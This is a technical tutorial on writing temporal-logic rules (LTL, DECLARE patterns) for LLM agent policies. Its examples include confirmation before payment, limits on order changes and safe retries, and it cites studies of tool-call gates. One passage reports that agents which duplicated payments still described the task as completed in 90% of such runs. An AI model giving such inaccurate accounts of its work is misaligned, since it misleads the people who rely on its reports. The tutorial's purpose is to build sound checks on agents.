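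The catalogue's two published formulas for precedence differ slightly. The online *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* has `¬pay W yes`, while the 1999 paper has `F pay → (¬pay U (yes ∧ ¬pay))`, which requires the `yes` to come at an earlier step than the payment. The formulas are equivalent if each step contains only one event. If a system records each user message in the same step as the action that follows it, only `¬pay W yes` accepts a payment made right after the user's `yes`.

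### DECLARE

Business-process researchers met the same problem and coined their own names for the stricter versions of precedence. Their constraint language, DECLARE, goes back to the doctoral theses of Maja Pesic and Marco Montali. According to Di Ciccio and Montali's *Declarative Process Specifications* (2022), it united separate lines of work on business processes, interactions between web services, and clinical guidelines.

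A DECLARE specification allows every run that breaks none of its constraints, whereas a flowchart allows only the runs its designer drew. DECLARE therefore suits an agent that chooses its own steps. Di Ciccio and Montali illustrate this with university admission. A candidate must create an account before registering for a selection round, but may do other things in between. Each evaluation needs a registration before it, and a second evaluation needs a new registration.

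The link between account and registration is plain precedence, written in DECLARE as `Precedence(account, register)`. The link between registration and evaluation is alternate precedence, in which each occurrence of the later event requires a new occurrence of the earlier one. A confirmation rule for payments usually needs alternate precedence, so that each payment requires a new confirmation.

Di Ciccio and Montali also distinguish a constraint's activation, the event that makes it relevant, from its target, what must then be true. In every version of precedence in this section, the activation is the payment. A run with no payment satisfies every version vacuously, so a test of whether an agent asks before paying should count only runs in which it paid.

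### A fresh yes for every payment

Plain precedence protects the stretch from the start of the run to the first `yes`. To get alternate precedence, the same protection has to begin again after each payment:

```
(¬pay W yes) ∧ G(pay → X_w(¬pay W yes))
```

The part after `∧` is an absence rule with the after-until scope. Each `pay` starts a ban on further payments that lasts until the next `yes`. Without `X_w`, every run that contains a payment would violate the formula, because `¬pay` is false at the payment step.

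The ordinary next operator would also be wrong here, because it would reject `yes, pay`, where no step follows the payment. This mistake is easy to miss in testing because the shopping agent normally calls `finish` after paying. It shows up when a length limit ends a run directly after the payment.

Di Ciccio and Montali write the rule with operators that look backwards:

```
Y p     is true at a step  if  there is a previous step and p is true there
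p S q   is true at a step  if  q is true at this step or an earlier one,
                               and p is true at every step since then

alternate precedence:   G(pay → Y(¬pay S yes))
```

Y stands for "yesterday" and S for "since". The formula requires every payment to have a `yes` at an earlier step, with no other payment in between. With one event per step, it is equivalent to the version with `X_w`. It never refers to a later step, so it avoids the problem at the end of the run. It rejects a payment at the first step because Y is false there.

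Di Ciccio and Montali give sample traces for this constraint. In the shopping agent's events, one that they accept is:

`yes, pay, show, yes, yes, show, pay`

An extra `yes` does no harm, and other events may come between the `yes` and the payment.

Alternate precedence can describe much more than permissions. In *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025) translated well-formed workflow nets into DECLARE. These nets are process models with branches, loops and parallel parts. They used only alternate precedence, "at most once" and a constraint on the last event, and proved that the translation allows exactly the same runs as the original net.

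### A yes directly before the payment

DECLARE has a still stricter version called chain precedence. It requires a `yes` at the step immediately before each payment:

```
G(pay → Y yes)
```

Chain precedence rules written without backward-looking operators can miss a violation at the first step. *Time to Reason* (2026), a paper on training neural networks with temporal rules, lists chain precedence as `G(X B → A)`, which becomes `G(X pay → yes)` for the shopping agent. This formula accepts `pay, finish`, a run with an unauthorised payment, because it requires a `yes` only before payments at the second step or later. Di Ciccio and Montali list a trace of this kind as a violation. Adding `¬pay` forbids a payment at the first step and gives `¬pay ∧ G(X pay → yes)`.

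Here are the three versions on five short runs:

| Trace | Plain | Alternate | Chain (DECLARE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `yes, pay` | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| `yes, pay, pay` | satisfied | violated | violated |
| `yes, yes, pay, pay` | satisfied | violated | violated |
| `yes, no, pay` | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| `yes, read_order, pay` | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

Every run that satisfies chain precedence also satisfies alternate precedence, and every run that satisfies alternate precedence also satisfies plain precedence.

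Chain precedence correctly rejects `yes, no, pay`, but only because the `no` comes immediately before the payment. It also rejects `yes, read_order, pay`, in which the agent rechecked the order before paying, for the same reason. The verdict also depends on what the trace includes. If a developer starts recording a harmless event that falls between the `yes` and the payment, an agent that behaves exactly as before will begin to break the rule. In traces like those of Xiao and colleagues, where user messages have no position of their own, a `yes` can never occupy the step before a payment.

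OpenAI uses similar wording for sensitive information, promising that ChatGPT asks for confirmation "immediately before sending it", even if the user approved the website or the task earlier. Presumably, an old approval should not count, but harmless steps between the confirmation and the sending are still allowed. A designer can express this by listing the events that should cancel an approval.

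All three versions follow from one formula with a blank for that list:

```
G(pay → Y(¬cancel S yes))
```

A `yes` gives permission, a payment requires it, and any event in `cancel` ends it.

| Version | Events in `cancel` |
|---|---|
| Plain precedence | none |
| Alternate precedence | `pay` |
| Chain precedence (DECLARE) | every event except `yes` |

Most confirmation rules need a list somewhere between the last two rows.

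### Two confirmations in advance

Suppose the order involves two charges, one for the goods and one for delivery. The user approves both before the agent pays either, which gives the trace `yes, yes, pay, pay`. Alternate precedence rejects this trace because it requires a new `yes` between one payment and the next, and here both approvals come before the first payment.

The verdict is wrong for this user but right for one who said "yes" twice only because the agent seemed slow, not to allow a second payment. The two traces are identical, so no formula over these events can give the right verdict in both cases.

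A rule that payments must never outnumber confirmations would accept `yes, yes, pay, pay` and still reject `yes, pay, pay`. LTL can express this rule only up to a fixed maximum count, and the rule would let the impatient user's agent pay twice. Alternate precedence is the safer default because its mistakes here lead to an extra question, while the counting rule's mistakes can lead to a second payment.

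Interface design can remove the problem. In Anthropic's browser agent, a user chooses "Allow this action" to approve one particular action. A shopping agent that worked this way would ask about the goods, pay for them, and only then ask about delivery and pay for that. The trace would be `yes, pay, yes, pay`, which alternate precedence accepts.

### A withdrawn yes

Alternate precedence accepts `yes, no, pay`, although the user changed their mind before the agent paid. The formula doesn't mention `no`, so the earlier permission survives it. One remedy is a separate absence rule with the after-until scope, which says that after a `no` there may be no payment until a new `yes`:

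```
G((no ∧ ¬yes) → (¬pay W yes))
```

This rule rejects `yes, no, pay` and accepts `yes, no, yes, pay`. It does not replace alternate precedence, because it also accepts `pay` in a run where the user never said anything.

Adding `no` to the list of cancelling events combines the two rules in one formula:

```
G(pay → Y(¬(pay ∨ no) S yes))
```

A `stop` also belongs on the list, because a user who stops the agent between the `yes` and the payment would not expect the earlier `yes` to still count.

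DECLARE users might try a shortcut here that goes wrong. In an extension called Branched DECLARE, which Barbaro and colleagues use, a blank can hold a set of events. Putting both `pay` and `no` into the blank for the payment gives:

```
G((pay ∨ no) → Y(¬(pay ∨ no) S yes))
```

The formula now requires a `yes` before the user's `no`, as it does before a payment. It therefore rejects `show, no, finish`, even though the agent obeyed the user's refusal. The formula should list `no` only among the events that cancel a permission.

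Cancelling on every `no` has a minor drawback. If the user approves the order and then answers "no" to a question about gift wrapping, the agent must ask about the payment again. Avoiding this requires separate propositions for the two answers.

### Show, then yes, then pay

A `yes` means little if the user gave it before seeing the order. In `yes, show, pay`, the agent shows the price after the user agrees, then pays without waiting for the user to respond to the price. Every version of the rule so far accepts this run except DECLARE's chain precedence, which rejects it only because `show` comes between `yes` and `pay`.

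The obvious first attempt is plain precedence with the after scope: after the agent shows the order, no payment before a `yes`. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* supplies this formula for the combination:

```
G ¬show ∨ F(show ∧ (¬pay W yes))
```

It rejects `yes, show, pay` as intended, but it accepts this run:

`show, pay, show`

The agent paid without permission and then showed the order again, perhaps as a receipt. The formula requires only that the rule hold after at least one `show`, and the rule holds trivially after the last one because no payment follows. The catalogue's after scope is supposed to start at the first occurrence, and the 1999 paper's regular expression for the same combination correctly rejects the run. The LTL formula `¬show W (show ∧ (¬pay W yes))` also rejects it.

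Even the corrected formula accepts a payment in a run with no `show` at all, because a scope that never opens imposes nothing. The catalogue has a better fit in its precedence chain with two causes and one effect:

```
F pay → (¬pay U (show ∧ ¬pay ∧ X(¬pay U yes)))
```

If the run contains a payment, the agent must not pay until it has shown the order, and from the next step on it must not pay until the user has said yes. The formula rejects `yes, show, pay` because the only `yes` comes before the `show`, so `X(¬pay U yes)` fails. It accepts `yes, show, yes, pay` because a second `yes` follows the `show`.

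OpenAI's rule for sensitive information is a precedence rule. ChatGPT must first explain what it will share, where it will send it and why, and then ask for confirmation. It can send the information only after the user answers `yes`.

As with chain response, chain precedence is a different rule in DECLARE than in the catalogue, and neither rule implies the other. The run `yes, pay` satisfies DECLARE's rule but not the catalogue's, because the agent never showed the order. The run `show, yes, read_order, pay` satisfies the catalogue's rule but not DECLARE's. A developer who asks a colleague or a language model for "the chain precedence formula" should therefore say which one they mean.

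The catalogue also has a chain with one cause and two effects, which *Precedence Chain Property Pattern* describes. It suits a combination of actions that needs permission although each part alone does not. Suppose a shop lets its agent make refunds freely and charge small amounts freely, but wants a `yes` before an exchange, meaning a refund followed by a new payment:

```
F(refund ∧ X F pay) → (¬refund U yes)
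```

The runs `refund, finish` and `yes, refund, pay` both satisfy this rule. The run `refund, yes, pay` violates it, even though the user agreed before the payment, because the permission must come before the whole sequence. The agent therefore has to determine by the time it issues the refund whether it will also need to make a payment later.

Neither catalogue chain requires a fresh cause for every effect, so the formula for `show`, `yes` and `pay` has the same weakness as plain precedence. After one `show` and one `yes`, the agent may pay as often as it likes. A complete confirmation rule can instead combine four short formulas:

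```
¬pay W show                   no payment before a show
G(pay → X_w(¬pay W show))     after a payment, none until a new show
G(show → (¬pay W yes))        after any show, no payment until a yes
G(no → (¬pay W yes))          after any no, no payment until a yes
```

The top two lines express alternate precedence between `show` and `pay`. The other two ensure that the `yes` comes after the latest `show` and the latest `no`.

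| Trace | Catalogue's chain | Four formulas |
|---|---|---|
| `show, yes, pay` | satisfied | satisfied |
| `yes, show, pay` | violated | violated |
| `show, yes, pay, pay` | satisfied | violated |
| `show, yes, no, pay` | satisfied | violated |
| `show, yes, show, pay` | satisfied | violated |

In the last row, the agent displayed the order again after the user had agreed. If the price had changed, the user's earlier `yes` does not apply to the new price. If nothing had changed, following the rule means asking the user one unnecessary question.

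Keeping the formulas separate also makes it easier to see what was missing when one fails, and to add new rules. If the agent can also call `edit`, adding `G(edit → (¬pay W show))` requires it to show the new version before paying, and the formula for `show` then requires a new `yes`.

### Which payment the yes was for

The four formulas accept this run:

`show, yes, pay, show, yes, pay`

It may record either two purchases, each of which the user saw and approved, or one purchase followed by a receipt, a "yes" in reply to "Did everything go well?", and a second charge for the same order. Recording offers and receipts as separate events would distinguish the two cases.

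The formulas in this section do not check the amount paid or who receives it. If the agent shows a price of 40 dollars, the user says yes and the agent pays 400, the trace is still `show, yes, pay`, which satisfies every formula. The travel agent of Anand and colleagues has separate propositions for each route, which works because its designers could list the routes in advance. Nobody can list every price and seller, so the rule has to compare the arguments of the payment with the details that the user approved.

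## Existence, response and bounded existence rules

The run `login, finish` satisfies every stop rule and confirmation rule so far, because the agent does nothing they forbid. To rule out this run, a specification needs rules that require an action. The existence pattern requires an event at some point, and the response pattern requires one after each occurrence of another event. Bounded existence rules limit how often an event may happen, and they are harder to write correctly than they look.

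### Logging a case before finishing

Suppose the shop wants a written record of every case. It gives the agent another tool, `log`, which adds a note to the case file, and the rule "the agent must log the case before it finishes". There are two obvious formulas:

```
F log
¬finish W log
```

`F log` and `¬finish W log` both accept `login, log, finish` and reject `login, finish`. If a length limit cuts a run short, as in `login, pay`, `F log` rejects it, but `¬finish W log` accepts it because the agent never finished. The weak until formula is closer to the English sentence. However, the shop badly needs a note when a run breaks off right after a payment, so `F log` may be closer to what the shop wants.

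The formula `¬finish W log` is also a precedence rule, since it requires `log` to occur before any `finish`. For existence with the before scope, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives the formula `¬finish W (log ∧ ¬finish)`, which means the same when each step holds one event.

The catalogue's page, *Existence Property Pattern*, gives program termination as the classic use of the pattern. An agent's run always ends, so `F finish` instead tests whether the agent closed the run itself or something cut it off.

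The page also suggests filling the blank with a combination of events. This works well with "or". For example, `¬finish W (log ∨ handoff)` lets the agent pass the case to a human instead of logging it. It fails with "and", because `F(log ∧ show)` requires both events at the same step and so rejects every run of the shopping agent. The rule "log the case and show the order" needs `F log ∧ F show`.

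Existence also ignores what happens after the required event. Both formulas for the logging rule accept this run:

`login, log, pay, finish`

The agent wrote its note before it paid, so the note can't record the payment. If every payment must appear in the file, the rule has to tie the note to the payment, as the response pattern `G(pay → F log)` does.

### One close for many opens

A coding agent opens and closes files, and its developers want every opened file to be closed later. The usual formula is:

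```
G(open → F close)
```

It accepts `open, close` and rejects `open, close, open`. It also accepts this run:

`open, open, open, close`

The single `close` comes after all three `open`s, so it counts as a response to each. *Response Property Pattern* notes that each cause need not have its own effect. On a finite run, the formula only requires a `close` after the last `open`, so an agent that opens fifty files and closes one at the end satisfies it.

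A run with no `open` satisfies the formula vacuously. If an agent opens files in 10 of 100 test runs and leaves a file open in each of those 10, a report would still show that 90% of the runs satisfied the rule. Any such figure should appear with the number of runs that contain an `open`.

DECLARE has a stricter version called alternate response, which requires a `close` before the next `open`:

```
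G(open → X(¬open U close))
```

The X skips the step where `open` occurs, because `¬open` is false there. The strong next operator is correct here because an `open` at the last step has no `close` after it and should violate the formula. The formula rejects `open, open, open, close`. It also rejects `open, open, close, close`, in which the agent may have compared two files and then closed both, so it suits a tool that can hold only one file open at a time.

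For several open files, the events have to include the file. With two known files, a and b, the rule becomes:

```
G(open_a → F close_a) ∧ G(open_b → F close_b)
```

The run `open_a, open_b, close_b` now violates the rule, as it should, because closing b no longer counts as a response to opening a. The agent may still close the files in any order.

Plain response is a liveness property while the run lasts, since a `close` could still come later. A gate cannot enforce it, because a gate can block a call but cannot make the agent issue one.

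### Restrictions on the way to the response

Often the response must come before something else happens. After the shopping agent changes an order with `edit`, for instance, it should show the new version before it pays. The formula follows from plain response in two moves. `F show` is short for `true U show`, which allows anything to happen before the `show`, and replacing `true` with `¬pay` excludes payments:

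```
G(edit → F show)
G(edit → (true U show))
G(edit → (¬pay U show))
```

The last line is a constrained response. It accepts `edit, show, yes, pay` and rejects `edit, pay, show`, which plain response would accept. It also rejects `edit, finish`, because the agent changed the order and never showed the result. A weak until, as in the rule for `edit` in the confirmation section, would accept `edit, finish`.

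With one event per step, this is also the catalogue's formula for existence with the after-until scope, which requires a `show` after each `edit` and before the next `pay`. Two people can therefore classify the same rule under different patterns and still agree on which runs satisfy it. DECLARE's alternate response is similar, but its forbidden event is the stimulus itself and its formula adds an X (next) operator.

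The second variant requires the response at the very next step. A shop might require the agent to read an order back immediately after changing it:

```
G(edit → X read_order)
```

This is stricter than it sounds. In the run `edit, no, read_order`, the agent's next action was the right one, but a message from the user arrived first, so the formula reports a violation. Letting `message` stand for `yes ∨ no ∨ stop ∨ resume` repairs it:

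```
G(edit → X(message U read_order))
```

Only user messages may now come between the change and the reading. The shorter formula already means this in traces like those of Xiao and colleagues, where messages are not separate steps.

A fifth of the response specifications that Dwyer and colleagues collected used one of these two variants. The constrained form appeared in 41 and the next-step form in 8. Plain response was therefore too weak for the people who wrote these specifications.

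### Rules that need both response and precedence

Response and precedence both link a cause to an effect, but in opposite directions. Precedence requires a cause before each effect, and response requires an effect after each cause. For the user's `yes` and the payment, this gives:

| Trace | Response: `G(yes → F pay)` | Precedence: `¬pay W yes` |
|---|---|---|
| `show, yes, pay` | satisfied | satisfied |
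| `show, yes, finish` | violated | satisfied |
| `show, pay, finish` | satisfied | violated |
| `show, finish` | satisfied | satisfied |

An agent under the response rule alone may pay without asking, while one under the precedence rule alone may ask, receive a `yes` and never place the order. A rule needs both patterns when the agent can fail the user in both ways. This combination is called succession in DECLARE. Response is enough for the files, because an agent that closes a file it never opened does little harm.

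The response half needs an exit. In `show, yes, no, finish` the user changed their mind, and the agent was right not to pay, yet `G(yes → F pay)` rejects the run. Listing the events that release the agent from its duty fixes this:

```
G(yes → F(pay ∨ no ∨ stop))
```

Even together, plain precedence and plain response do not pair the events one to one, since `yes, pay, pay` satisfies both. A reasonable combination for this agent is alternate precedence for payments and plain response, with its exits, for the user's `yes`. Alternate precedence requires a fresh `yes` for every payment, which is sensible because the agent controls when it pays. Alternate response is less suitable because it would reject `yes, yes, pay`, where the user causes the violation by impatiently repeating `yes`.

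### An order may be modified only once

Limits on how often something may happen were rare in the 1999 survey, but customer-service policies contain them. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) lists business rules from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. One rule is that an order "can only be exchanged or returned once". This requires a single limit on the proposition `exchange ∨ return`, because separate limits on `exchange` and `return` would allow the run `exchange, return`, which the rule forbids.

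For the shopping agent, take the rule "an order may be modified only once". The formula given earlier for refunds works here too:

```
¬F(edit ∧ X F edit)
```

Somebody who looks for a limit of two in the catalogue finds a different kind of formula:

```
¬P W (P W (¬P W (P W G ¬P)))
```

Read from left to right, the formula for at most two occurrences describes a run in which P is false for a while, then true, then false, then true again, and then false for good. Any of these stretches may be empty or last to the end of the run, so a run with one occurrence or none also satisfies it. *Occurrence Specification Patterns* builds the formula for three occurrences by adding one more pair of stretches.

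Like the elevator formula, these formulas count stretches of consecutive steps in which P is true, not individual steps. The run `pay, pay, pay` is one stretch, so it satisfies the limit of two and would also satisfy a limit of one. The catalogue's page describes consecutive occurrences as "a single instance with bounded existence", although they count separately in a response chain.

The formula fails here because it lacks the next operator. A formula whose only temporal operators are U and W cannot distinguish one step from several identical steps in a row, so it cannot distinguish `pay` from `pay, pay, pay`. This is an advantage in hardware models, where a signal that stays high for three clock ticks has gone high once. Redefining an event as a change of value, as Chechik and Păun did, would not help with payments either, because `pay` changes from false to true once and then stays true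 for three steps.

For an agent, repeats without anything in between are the ones to worry about most. An agent stuck in a loop issues the same call again and again, and a model that requests several calls at once puts them next to each other in the trace. A formula that counts events has to step past each one with X before it looks for the next:

```
at most two    ¬F(P ∧ X F(P ∧ X F P))
at least two   F(P ∧ X F P)
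```

The line for "at most two" says that no three occurrences exist. Adding the line for "at least two" gives "exactly two". Here are the two ways of counting, each with a limit of two edits:

| Trace | Catalogue's LTL formula | Event-counting formula |
|---|---|---|
| `edit, show, edit` | satisfied | satisfied |
| `edit, edit, edit` | satisfied | violated |
| `edit, edit, show, edit` | satisfied | violated |
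| `edit, show, edit, show, edit` | violated | violated |

The catalogue's regular expression for the same pattern does count events. For at most k edits it is:

```
(([-edit]*; edit)?)^k; [-edit]*
```

The part in the outer brackets matches any number of other events and then one `edit`. The question mark makes this part optional, and the expression repeats it k times, after which no further `edit` is allowed. Each `edit` in the trace uses up one repetition, so `edit, edit, edit` fails when k is 2. The catalogue's LTL formula and its regular expression therefore give different results for this run when both use plain event names.

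### Formulas against a counter

For a limit of k, the event-counting formula contains k + 1 nested copies of the event, so a limit of 100 edits takes 101 copies. The catalogue's formula contains 2k + 1 copies of P, or 201 for the same limit. The catalogue's version for tools that lack the weak until contains 4k + 1. The regular expression is short on paper only because the exponent abbreviates the copies.

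A program can do the same job by counting each `edit` and reporting a violation when the count exceeds k. Raising the limit from 2 to 100 only requires changing a constant, and memory use grows only with the number of digits in the count. Formulas are convenient for limits of one or two, where they combine easily with other rules, but a counter is better for larger limits.

A scope makes the counter slightly harder to get right. For the rule "at most two edits between `show` and `yes`", the counter starts when a `show` opens the scope and resets to zero when a `yes` closes it. A second `show` must not reset the counter, because the catalogue's scope is still open. Otherwise an agent could edit the order without limit by showing it after every second edit.

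Neither version adds up amounts, so a cap on total spending needs more than a count of `pay` events. The count also combines all orders unless each order has its own counter or propositions.

### At-most-once rules in LeanGuard

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks each proposed tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their retail rules allow each order at most one modification and at most one exchange. They tested the gate with five Qwen models on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench.

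The exchange limit stopped 7 calls and the modification limit stopped 158. This difference is due more to the rule than to the agents. Sankar and colleagues point out that their limit on modifications is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Based on their counts, at least 143 of the 158 calls broke none of the formalised rules taken from the benchmark.

The list in *The Art of Tool Interface Design* shows how such a limit can be too strict. Another of its rules requires the agent to change the address first when a customer wants to change both the address and the items of a pending order, so the agent must be allowed to modify an order twice. If one proposition, `edit`, covers both kinds of change, "at most one `edit`" forbids this sequence. Separate propositions for address and item changes, with a limit on each and a precedence rule between them, would allow it.

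A limit that is too strict can prevent an agent from completing tasks. In the retail tasks, the success rate fell from 73.9% without the gate to 66.0% with the gate and an explanation of each refusal. Other rules were active in the same runs, so the modification limit may not account for the whole drop.

### A payment retried after a timeout

Suppose the agent calls `pay` and no answer arrives within the time limit. It calls `pay` again, and this time the shop confirms the payment:

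`show, yes, pay, pay, finish`

Whether a retried payment call results in one payment or two depends on whether the first call took effect. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) explain in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that the response an agent sees is separate from the effect on the server. A payment may succeed even though its response is lost, and the retry then repeats the payment.

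The verdict of an at-most-once rule depends on which of these the proposition records. One designer might count calls, and another might count calls that reported success:

| What happened to the first call | Actual charges | Counting calls | Counting reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | 1 | violated | satisfied |
| It ran, but the response got lost | 2 | violated | satisfied |
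| It ran late, after the agent's retry | 2 | violated | satisfied |

A rule that counts calls flags the harmless retry in the top row as a violation, while one that counts reported successes misses both double charges. Neither rule can distinguish the rows, because the agent's side of the trace is the same in all of them.

Counting calls can also undercount charges. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) includes a fault in which the network delivers one request twice. The trace then contains a single `pay` call, but the customer pays twice. Only the payment service's record of charges gives the right count in every case.

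Li tested nine models in a sandbox of six simulated services, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. When a response was lost, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying, and duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in transit, the check found nothing, the models retried, and 56% of runs ended with a duplicate. The duplicate rate was 74% when the network delivered the request twice.

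In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so its final report can't replace the service's record. Li also counts a double charge as a duplicate when the agent later refunds it. An at-most-once formula does too, because `pay, pay, refund` breaks the rule at the second step and no later event can undo that. A shop that cares only about the final balance needs a different rule.

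Li proves that better checking cannot solve the problem of the late request. The proof compares two situations that begin with the same timeout. In the first, the original request never runs, while in the second it runs after a long delay. Until that delay ends, every lookup gives the same answer in both. An agent that always completes the task in the first situation must retry after some finite time. If the delay in the second situation is longer than that, the agent sees the same answers and retries there too, so the customer pays twice.

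The argument assumes that nobody knows how late a request can run. If the limit is known, the agent can wait until it has passed and then check whether the request ran. When every late request ran after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking achieved exactly-once results in 99% of runs. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

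A rule for retries therefore needs events for outcomes as well as calls. Let `failed` mean that the service has given definite proof that the earlier payment ended without a charge and will not run later. Then "pay at most once, but a failed payment may be repeated" becomes:

```
G(pay → X_w(¬pay W failed))
```

After each payment, the agent may not pay again until a `failed` arrives. With `unknown` for a timeout and `paid` for a confirmed payment, the formula gives these verdicts:

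| Trace | Verdict |
|---|---|
| `pay, paid, pay` | violated |
| `pay, unknown, pay` | violated |
| `pay, failed, pay` | satisfied |
| `pay, unknown, failed, pay` | satisfied |

Sankar and colleagues treat an unknown outcome with the same caution. LeanGuard records a reservation before a tool runs, and that reservation counts as the single use of an operation that the policy allows only once. If the outcome stays unknown, the reservation remains, so a payment that never ran can leave the order unpaid until someone establishes what happened.

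An idempotency key is a label that the client attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the outcome of the first. An agent that does not know whether its request succeeded can therefore retry safely, instead of choosing between risking a double charge and risking an unpaid order. When Li let every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

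For the formula, two calls with the same key are one payment. A proposition `pay_new`, true only when a call uses a key that has not appeared before in the run, can replace `pay`:

```
G(pay_new → X_w(¬pay_new W failed))
```

The retry under the old key no longer counts, and a payment under a changed key still does. This matches the condition in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), which treats a retry as justified if a valid key protects it, or if everything the agent has seen rules out both an existing effect and a later one. A "not found" result from a lookup that may lag does not meet this condition.

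Models don't always reuse the original key when they retry a request. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and also displayed an invalid one. When the prompt labeled the invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases, used the invalid key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time. Similarly, the few duplicates remaining in Li's study came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Li proposes that the software around the model fix one key for each intended payment and overwrite any other key that the model supplies on a retry.

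## Choosing a pattern for an English rule

People write policies for agents in English, and one sentence often fits several patterns. Take a new rule for the shopping agent: "verify identity before changing an account". It needs two more tools: `verify`, which checks who the user is, and `change`, which alters the account, for example its delivery address. The sentence could mean any of these:

```
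¬change W verify                 no change without an earlier check
F(verify ∧ F change)             do both, in this order
F verify ∧ (¬change W verify)    check in every run, and before any change
```

The word "before" suggests the top formula, which is plain precedence. The middle formula encodes the sentence as a list of steps. It rejects `login, finish`, where the agent had nothing to change, and accepts `change, verify, change`, where the agent changed the account before verifying anything. The bottom formula also rejects `login, finish`, which makes sense only if the shop wants to know who it is talking to in every run.

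Agreeing on precedence still leaves a choice between its plain, alternate and chain versions, as with confirmation before payment.

### PROPEL's questions

George Avrunin, who co-wrote the catalogue, ran into this problem when he and other colleagues tried to express real requirements with the patterns. *PROPEL*, by Smith, Avrunin and colleagues, reports that the patterns missed subtle differences between possible readings. The catalogue's website has notes on variations, but users have to notice that they need one and know the logic well enough to write it. PROPEL, short for "property elucidation", turns each pattern into a template with explicit options.

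Their example is a response rule: after somebody pushes the elevator button, the elevator closes its doors. The template raises six questions about it:

- May somebody push the button several times before the doors close?
- May the doors close several times after a push?
- May other events happen between the push and the closing?
- May the doors close before anyone has pushed the button?
- Must somebody push the button at some point?
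- Does the rule apply again to pushes after the doors have closed?

Each of the six questions has two answers, so this sentence has 2⁶ = 64 versions. Users can answer by choosing English phrases or by editing a diagram of a finite automaton, a machine that reads events one by one and changes state. Changing either the phrases or the diagram updates the other. The completed elevator rule is four English sentences long. In DECLARE's terms, it combines alternate precedence with response, since every closing needs a new push before it and every push needs a closing after it.

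PROPEL's template for absence has no options. This fits the stop rule, where the only difficulties were choosing the scope and deciding what counts as a `stop` or a `delete`. PROPEL treats scope as a separate choice, and an event that opens or closes a scope cannot appear in the rule. Alternate precedence, in which each payment starts a new ban on payments, therefore cannot be expressed with a scope, because a payment would both open the scope and appear in the rule. It has to come from the precedence template's options.

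For the identity rule, the questions from the precedence and response templates come down to whether certain short runs are acceptable. Here are the answers one shop might give:

| Question | Run that decides it | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| May verification repeat before a change? | `verify, verify, change` | yes |
| May other steps come in between? | `verify, read_order, change` | yes |
| Does one check cover several changes? | `verify, change, change` | no |
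| Does a new check allow a new change? | `verify, change, verify, change` | yes |
| May a check have no change after it? | `verify, finish` | yes |
| May a run contain no check? | `login, finish` | yes |

These answers give alternate precedence, `G(change → Y(¬change S verify))`. If one check were enough for several changes, the rule would be plain precedence.

The question about a new check matters because answering "no" would limit the agent to one change per run, however often it verified the user. Answering "no" to `verify, finish` would add the response rule `G(verify → F change)`. That would be a bad rule for this shop, because the agent would have to change something even when a customer proves their identity and then only asks a question.

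Another shop could reasonably require only one check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a retail policy from τ-bench under which the agent "should always first confirm the user ID" before any task. The word "first" suggests that one check at the start covers everything that follows, which is plain precedence.

Their formal version of this policy also requires that the lookup found a user and that this user owns the order, which PROPEL's questions don't cover. The policy allows confirmation by email or by name and zip code, but their example formula includes only the email lookup. Taken alone, the formula would reject an agent that had correctly checked the name and zip code. Anyone writing such a rule therefore also has to decide which calls, with which results, count as `verify`.

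### How often people write the wrong formula

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people translate between English and LTL. They first had 90 students write questions for one another, then used the most revealing ones in surveys of three other groups. Members of the smallest group explained their reasoning aloud.

| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
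|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

All the researchers had met LTL before, and most worked at least partly in formal methods. Each wrote only two formulas, so the 28% is based on 58 answers. The sentences described coloured lights or a toy locomotive and were simpler than most policies. However, the students were supposed to check only the syntax of their formulas, and a tool that tested the meaning might have caught some errors.

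The most common mistake in writing formulas was a missing G. One of the study's examples is `G(x → y)` in place of `G(x → G y)`, the same mistake as writing `G(stop → ¬delete)` for the stop rule. Many students, including 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, also mistook U for W when reading formulas.

Some formulas had an extra operator, such as `G(Red) U ¬Red`. By the definition of U, this formula is true of any run that starts with the red light off, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable. Even specialists writing about errors in LTL can overlook that the right-hand side of U may already be true at the start.

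Another misconception is that in `x U y`, x must become false when y becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) sets this reading beside the correct one and also gives the formula "no cookie until the homework is done". Under the mistaken reading, a child who finishes the homework would have to eat a cookie at that moment.

Later research in the same line studied finite traces, the kind that agents produce. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed two classes at a British university and people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logic. These groups had to give two versions of each formula, one for finite traces and one for infinite traces. An American class new to temporal logic answered questions about infinite traces only, first after reading a textbook and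 again after a lecture.

| Group | Wrong formulas | Wrong verdicts on a given trace |
|---|---|---|
| 22 students, 2023 | 21% | 2% |
| 18 students, 2024 | 25% | 3% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 34% | 8% |
| 31 beginners, after reading | 66% | 27% |
| 24 beginners, after a lecture | 63% | 20% |

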